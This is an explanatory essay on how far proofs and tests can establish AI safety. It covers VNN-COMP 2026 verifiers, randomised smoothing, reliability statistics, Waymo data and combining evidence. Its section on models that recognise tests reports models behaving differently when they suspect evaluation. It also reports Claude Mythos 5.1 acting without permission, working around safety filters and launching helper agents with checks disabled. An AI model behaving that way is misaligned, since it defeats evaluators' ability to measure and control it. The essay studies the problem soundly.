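A trained network is also a program, and a short one: it multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, over and over. The difficulty is in the numbers. Most networks in verification research use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input *x*, two neurons and one output *y*:

*a* = ReLU(*x*), *b* = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*.

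This network computes the absolute value of *x*. Suppose *x* is between −1 and 1, and the specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum of *y* is 1, so the network meets the specification, but the verifier has not yet proved this.

The simplest method passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*, and *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1. The output is their sum, so it lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent when both depend on the same *x*. The first neuron reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and the second neuron is then 0.

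Splitting the range at 0 recovers the lost information:

| Range of *x* | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Range of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Every input falls into one of the two halves, and the output is at most 1 in both, which proves the specification. In a larger network, each neuron whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

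Better tools therefore postpone the splitting by keeping track of how each neuron's output depends on *x*. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, so *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (−*x* + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these two limits, the *x* cancels, which proves that *a* + *b* is at most 1 without any splitting. In deep networks these lines are also too loose, so the verifier still has to split some neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run the calculation on graphics processors.

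### What the 2026 competition solved

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between neural network verifiers. The organisers give each tool a network, a specification and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the specification or find an input that violates it. In 2026 the main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A few of them give an idea of the range:

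| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice meets ten fixed requirements |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same label |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Image generator | 500,000 to 68 million | The picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
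| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to some or all of 150,528 input values |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the specification in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, so AI is speeding up this field as well.

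The participants choose problems that their tools have some hope of solving, so a score of 94% does not mean that verification is nearly solved. The vision transformers, for example, were deliberately kept to two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A network with many parameters is also not necessarily hard to verify. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters but takes only five numbers as input, so a verifier has far fewer input dimensions to explore than with a photograph.

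Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen used an image classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every colour value. It labels 57% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that it would resist every such change on only 35%. Across six networks of this kind, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems unsettled after spending 1,000 seconds on each.

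Most of the image specifications are also local. A proof that small changes to one photograph will not change its label does not cover the next photograph, so someone has to run the verifier again. The aircraft system's requirements cover whole ranges of positions and speeds, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants. This is possible because the system takes five inputs, each with a clear physical meaning.

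The tools also cannot yet be trusted in the way a small kernel can. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure. One unfinished tool had 955, most of which seem to stem from a last-minute bug. The organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the given input. They have no such quick check for a claimed proof, so they include some networks with violations hidden where ordinary searches miss them. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, the whole verifier is part of the trusted base.

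### Certificates from random noise

Intervals and lines have to pass through every layer, which is why large networks are so difficult to verify. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this by treating the network as a black box and running it many times. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the network on each one, and returns the most common answer.

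Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network would answer "stop sign" for a fraction *p* of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who alters the photograph shifts this whole cloud of copies by the same amount. A small shift leaves the old and new clouds overlapping so heavily that *p* cannot drop far. Write *d* for the size of the alteration, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ(*z*) for the probability that a standard bell-curve quantity is below *z*. After the alteration, the fraction is still at least

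Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ).

The answer remains "stop sign" as long as this is more than one half, which is true for every alteration smaller than the radius

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so the system finds a lower limit by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "stop sign", then *p* is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, because a network with a lower *p* would produce such a run less than once in a thousand attempts. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values go from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. The formula for the radius is proved, but the lower limit used in it comes from a sample, so the certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

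A radius of 0.62 is small. An alteration of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical photograph, changes each value by less than half a step on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. More sampling increases the radius only slowly, to about 0.95 with 100,000 copies that all agree. Adding more noise increases σ but makes the photographs harder to recognise, which lowers *p*.

Network size affects only the amount of computation, although a thousand runs per answer is a lot for a large model. Text is a bigger obstacle, because the guarantee needs a sensible measure of distance between inputs. A small edit to a sentence, such as inserting "not", can reverse its meaning, while slightly changing one brightness value in an image of a stop sign never turns the sign into something else.

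### Proofs that use an explanation

General-purpose verifiers don't use an explanation of why a network behaves as it does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation could shorten proofs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to find the largest number in a list.

The most direct way to prove a network's exact accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. If the inputs are lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this would take 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. For lists of ten numbers, it would take about 10¹⁸.

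A shorter proof can use the way the network works. Roughly, a transformer's *attention* gives each number in the list a weight, and another part of the network copies the heavily weighted numbers to the output. If larger numbers always get much more weight than smaller ones, and the copying works, then the network finds the maximum. There are only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers to compare, however long the list is. But this argument leaves out details of the network, and the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of everything left out. The lower limit it gives on the accuracy may therefore be well below the true figure.

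Gross and colleagues compared proofs that used different amounts of understanding and found that those that used more could be shorter. They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so an explanation can be judged by the bound it leads to. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations and lists two follow-ups, from 2024 and 2025. The method may well be useful for this purpose even if it is never used to prove anything about a chatbot.

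The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation accounts for most of a calculation but leaves 100 small remainders, each either +0.01 or −0.01, with no describable pattern. They largely cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.1. A proof cannot rely on this cancellation, so it has to allow for a sum of 1, which is ten times too large. After three such stages in a row, the allowance is about a thousand times too large and the bound is worthless, and large networks have many more than three stages.

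These transformers had a single layer and lacked several components that real language models have. Even so, Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying. They suggest settling for claims about typical behavior instead of the worst case, as the Alignment Research Center's heuristic estimates do.

Work on verifying language models has only begun, and no network in the 2026 competition generated text. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 paper by the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT. The paper describes its method, ZonoGPT, as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

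### Verifying what surrounds the network

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test whether stated properties of a program hold on random inputs. He does not object to formal methods in general, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) he argued that network weights are "completely intractable to reason about", since even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than any tool can usefully verify. This still holds two years later. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, and its specifications concerned small changes to a picture, a much simpler matter than whether a chatbot will deceive someone.

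His second point is that most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that proofs which ignore rounding are "completely irrelevant" to real networks, but this goes too far. If a verifier proves that an output stays below 1 and the specification allows up to 1.5, rounding errors of a millionth make no difference. They matter when the output comes very close to the limit, and Ladner and colleagues concede that in some borderline competition cases, whether the network meets the specification can depend on the software that runs it. One of the tools, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

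The usual reply to his first point is to verify the code around the network rather than the network itself. The warehouse robot, for example, is safe as long as it never exceeds 1 metre per second. A trained network can choose the speed, and a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the motor can reduce any higher speed to 1 metre per second. The proof about those lines has to cover every number the network might produce, but it doesn't require knowing how the network produces them. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem have the same form. A library that handles every input under 64 MB without a memory error will do so even when the input comes from a hostile AI.

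This works well when the danger lies in something that simple code can measure or block, such as a speed, a payment or access to a file, but badly when it lies in what a text means, because the only programs that can judge meaning are neural networks. The sentence classifier in the competition is an attempt to make such a network verifiable. Its designers took sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, produced variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then had to prove that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right label to every point in the smallest box around those lists. The designers suggest using verified classifiers like this one as filters in front of larger models. But the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so if somebody phrases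 the question in a new way and that model puts it outside the box, the guarantee does not apply.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit code at the tasks it does best, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expect that developers could replace networks with ordinary code with little or no loss of performance. If he is right, some tasks will always be left to networks, and the risks will remain. He also doubts that people could avoid those risks by building only tools that answer questions, because anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically. A verified barrier would still restrict such an agent, but only if somebody had put the agent behind it.

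The advocates of proof have accepted much of this in practice. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Tegmark helped coordinate the writing of the resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), Bengio and Russell helped plan it, and Dalrymple contributed. The report defines verification as giving "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, which leaves room for safety cases and estimates as well as proofs. It describes quantifying AI risk as an important open area of research, and states that the science at the time did not fully cover the risks of general-purpose AI.

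Researchers met in Singapore again in May 2026. They agreed that models that can undermine human control had become a major practical problem for safety testing. Developers were also increasingly using AI to oversee other AI, and people struggled to verify that oversight. The participants kept verification as a research priority and added societal resilience because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention would not be enough.

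## How low a failure rate testing can establish

No verifier can yet show that a chatbot will never deceive anyone, so developers have to test for deception. They can also use tests to estimate how often the system fails, by running it many times, counting the failures, and working out which failure probabilities fit that count. Even a test with no failures, the best possible result, supports a weaker claim than most people expect.

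### What a clean run is worth

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and testers run it *n* times. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that could plausibly have produced a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

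*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. A single failure would raise that limit to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. For 99% confidence with no failures, the 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood asks for about 46,000 failure-free demands to support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of that size on the Sizewell B shutdown software after regulators had licensed it.

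The 95% here describes the test. A system worse than the limit would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. To turn this into a degree of belief about one particular system, we also need to know what the assessor believed beforehand. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *m* runs are also clean is then

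∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If *m* equals *n*, this is just over one half. A million clean runs therefore leave only about an even chance that the next million will be clean, and about one chance in eleven that the next ten million will be.

The uniform prior also gives 95% belief that *p* is below about 3/*n*, so the two methods agree on the limit. But this prior is pessimistic, because it allows only one chance in a million that *p* is below one in a million. An assessor with good reasons to expect better can use a different prior, though most of the final confidence may then come from those reasons rather than from the test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without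 failure but can test for only a thousand, and so essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

### A million years of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test systems such as flight controls. The system is required to fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement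 would take a failure-free run three times as long as the average wait for a failure.

This requirement is ten times stricter than the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the FAA's figure would still mean a wait of 114,000 years with one copy. It is reasonable to demand 10⁻⁹ even though no test can show that a system achieves it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that fails at this rate has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. An aircraft also contains many such systems.

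### Why records of fixed bugs do not help

Programmers usually find and fix bugs during testing, and the program fails less and less often. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating this trend with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, on 11% after two, and on 0.08% after six. On average, each further fix cut the failure probability to about a quarter of what it had been.

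A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the requirement. If the trend continued, the program would meet it after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

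Real projects show the same diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, its average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, so nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures before those that cause rare ones. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

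A fix can also introduce a new bug, with no limit on how bad it might be. Littlewood therefore recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting clean runs from zero. This is awkward for AI developers, who update their models often. A programmer can at least see which lines a fix has changed, but further training can alter weights throughout a network. It is then hard to tell which earlier test results still apply.

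### Why redundant versions do not help enough

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failure by installing several copies of a part. Software developers can do something similar by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail about three times in 10¹² runs. For a program that runs once a second, this is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million failure rate for each version, so a modest amount of testing would seem to support a very strong claim.

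Without assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently, Butler and Finelli could say only that the failure probability per hour is between zero and about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

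One reason is that different people make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 7% of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, as in the experiment. If the versions failed independently, two given versions would fail together about once in two million inputs. Instead they would fail together about once in 20,000, because all their failures are among the same 1% of inputs.

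Testers also cannot easily check whether versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, the system fails a thousand times as often as calculated, but a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures.

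Redundancy helps, since voting systems are usually more reliable than single versions, but nobody knows by how much in a particular case. The same uncertainty applies when AI developers use one language model to check the work of another. If both were trained on much the same text, they probably tend to make errors on many of the same inputs, so multiplying their error rates could greatly underestimate how often both fail together.

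### When testing is faster than use

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. A system that acts rarely but that testers can run quickly builds up years of use in a short time. They calculated the average wait for one failure under the same requirement, with each test taking a tenth of a second:

| How often the system acts in use | Average testing time to one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
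| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They did not expect this to help much, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. But the exception fits well for AI models that are consulted infrequently, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. Suppose a model advises the operators of a chemical plant once a day on whether to shut down. If it takes ten seconds to answer, 10,000 copies can produce a billion answers in under 12 days, the equivalent of about 2.7 million years of use. If all the answers were right, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ failures per decision.

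If people ask a popular chatbot a billion questions a day, a billion tests cover one day of use, and the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ that those tests can establish would allow an average of three failures a day. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot will average no more than one failure a year, testers would have to ask it three years' worth of questions without seeing a failure. Agents that work on a task for hours are even harder to test, because each test also takes hours.

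Testing also requires judging whether each answer is right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that more of the doubt now concerned the simulation and the program that judges the results. People cannot read a billion chatbot answers, so another AI model would probably have to judge them. If it overlooks half of the failures at random, the limit on *p* doubles. If it always overlooks one kind of failure, the tests give no evidence about that kind, however many are run. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, people still have 100,000 answers to read.

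Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held twenty years later, and some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the whole protection system at Sizewell B. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, on how low a failure rate anyone can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

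### When the inputs change

The rule of three assumes testers draw their inputs from the same mix the system will receive in use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every thousand questions in a certain language, and one test question in 10,000 is in that language. A million tests would include about a hundred such questions, with a 90% chance that none would reveal the fault. In that case, the testers would report an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure probability. In a country where everybody uses that language, the true probability would be more than 300 times as high.

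Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one setting and predict its reliability in another. Some industries avoid the problem by simulating real use accurately, as makers of flight controls have long done. This is harder for developers of general-purpose AI, because people find new uses for a model after its release.

As with the absolute-value function, a low average failure probability is little protection against someone who chooses the inputs. An attacker who cannot find an input that works reliably can still keep trying. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, someone who sends it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting an answer.

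### Models that recognise tests

Given the same inputs, ordinary software behaves the same way in a test as in use. But a language model may detect small signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was shown 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. An earlier study, from 2025, found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for tasks in which the model works as an agent.

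Some of this skill may consist of recognising the format of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,733 prompts that separated format from context. The best open model scored only 0.622, and some models that had seemed good at spotting tests did no better than chance. These were open models, some quite small, so the result may not carry over to the strongest ones. But it suggests that testers could make tests harder to recognise by making them look more like ordinary use.

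A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, and the evidence on whether models do behave differently is mixed. Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less inclined to say it was being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), the model then misbehaved more often in some situations Anthropic staged to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do.

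Models also don't always say what they have noticed. For its September system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In some conversations the model appeared to think that it was in a test, didn't say so, and behaved well. In others it appeared to think that the situation was fake, and took an action without permission. Test recognition can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of these conversations as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is. The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unstated suspicion that it was being tested in about 29% of conversations in its main test of behaviour.

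Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of them. Of a million clean tests, only the 10,000 it did not recognise are evidence of how it behaves in use. The rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the model recognises every test, the tests set no limit at all. Nobody has shown that any current model behaves this way, but running more tests of the same kind cannot rule it out.

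Evaluators have started to discount such results. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios involving blackmail and murder. The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another model's alignment for a similar reason.

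One remedy is to build tests from real conversations by deleting the last reply and having the new model write its own. Even when Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages, traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected whether other models took it for a test. Another remedy is to monitor real use. Anthropic's internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or launching helper agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. This evidence has the major advantage of coming from real work, but it includes only what the monitor detected.

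### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A pass-or-fail test throws away information, because a query that fails once in a hundred attempts and one that fails once in a billion will both usually pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to use the difference. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they took more queries:

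1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 queries and measure the probability *q* of a bad answer to each.
2. Convert each *q* into a score, −ln(−ln *q*), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to estimate the riskiest query among 10,000 or 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. It means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *q* for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a *q* of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in a thousand has a *q* of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, a tester who has never received a bad answer could predict that the riskiest query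 in 10,000 has a *q* of 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a *q* of about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400.

Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they estimated the probability of one specific harmful answer to the riskiest query, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very wrong. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

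In a smaller but more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether these contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

These results are good for such small samples, and unlike estimates from a model's internals, the forecasts require no explanation of how the network works. But nothing guarantees that the line stays straight. The forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the sample size, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also drew both sets of queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the mix of users changes or attackers adapt to the model. As with estimates from a model's internals, a high forecast is therefore more useful to a developer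 than a low one.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best-known case of safety evidence built up from use. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. The US road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about twelve and a half years. At the time, this seemed to show that test driving could never be enough.

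By September 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The company calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) reports this as an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. With counts this large, chance alone could move the reduction by only about three percentage points either way. Waymo also reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to the headline *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026).

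The comparison with human drivers is more uncertain, because it depends on which drivers, roads and crashes one counts. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Waymo also has an interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, in data covering about 50 million miles.

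Waymo's mileage therefore provides strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2016 rate for human drivers, one would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would only just support the claim that the cars are no worse than people. Waymo has also changed its software over those miles, so not all of them were driven with the version now on the road.

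The distance is also small by the standards of aviation. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. A perfect record would show a failure rate of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about 75 billion miles without a failure. Waymo can keep adding miles because a crash harms only a few people and engineers can learn from it. A developer who fears that a model will help somebody cause an epidemic cannot collect evidence in the same way, because a single failure might lead to that epidemic.

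## Combining proof, tests and judgement into one level of confidence

A developer who cannot risk learning from failures must decide whether to release a system using the proofs, test results and expert opinions available beforehand. A regulator with a numerical limit would like to combine these into one figure. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but it requires probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate well, especially the probability that a convincing argument is wrong.

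### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the basic formula while studying dangers such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle accelerators. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A proof or a risk calculation supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a proof limits an AI system's failure probability to 10⁻⁹, its assumptions hold with probability 99.9%, and the system fails with probability 1% if they don't hold. The total is then

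10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is ten thousand times the figure in the theorem. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a stronger theorem would barely change it.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a report claims a risk of 10⁻⁹, an unknown error is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. They also applied the formula to their own paper. A reader who is 90% sure that they are wrong and that the report's 10⁻⁹ should stand, but gives a 10% chance to their corrected figure of 10⁻⁶, should still use about 10⁻⁷.

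To estimate P(A), they ask whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct. Serious work has gone wrong in each of these ways. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out one form of lithium's contribution to the yield. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

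Proof checkers deal with errors in the calculation. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 99.99%, the model with probability 99.9%, and the calculation is correct with probability 99%. The doubt about the whole argument is then roughly 1.1%. A trustworthy checker could remove nearly all the doubt about the calculation, leaving about 0.11%. After that, improving the checker further would achieve almost nothing, and the effort should go into the model.

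A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is usually less than 1, though Ord and colleagues think we have very little idea what value to give it. For example, one safety argument for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so survival alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected argument put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the earlier estimate.

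Adding a second, independent argument reduces the doubt faster than improving the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. But two proofs about the same world model share every error in that model, so they aren't independent.

### Assuming the worst about the doubt

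An assessor without a figure for P(X|not A) can set it to 1. This gives the earlier worst-case formula, *x* + *y* − *xy*, where *y* is the claimed limit and *x* is the doubt. Bishop and colleagues used it to examine safety engineers' common habit of gathering evidence for a strong claim and then making only a weaker one as a precaution.

Suppose an expert believes that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and wants to treat "once in 1,000" as certain. The formula requires

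*x* + 0.0001 − 0.0001*x* ≤ 0.001,

so *x* can be at most about 0.0009. The expert needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. Making that claim stronger still hardly helps, because even "never fails" would need 99.9%. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the doubt would have to be below one in a billion, and no expert can tell that degree of belief from one a thousand times weaker.

Tests relax this requirement quickly. Before any testing, an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands must accept a worst-case probability of failure of 0.0105 per demand. After only 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls to 0.00057, because the tests have ruled out a system that always fails and made one that fails often very unlikely. Further tests can never bring the figure below 0.0005, because the worst case assumes that, if the expert is right, the system fails at exactly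 that rate. A lower figure requires some confidence that the system has no faults at all.

### The probability of perfection

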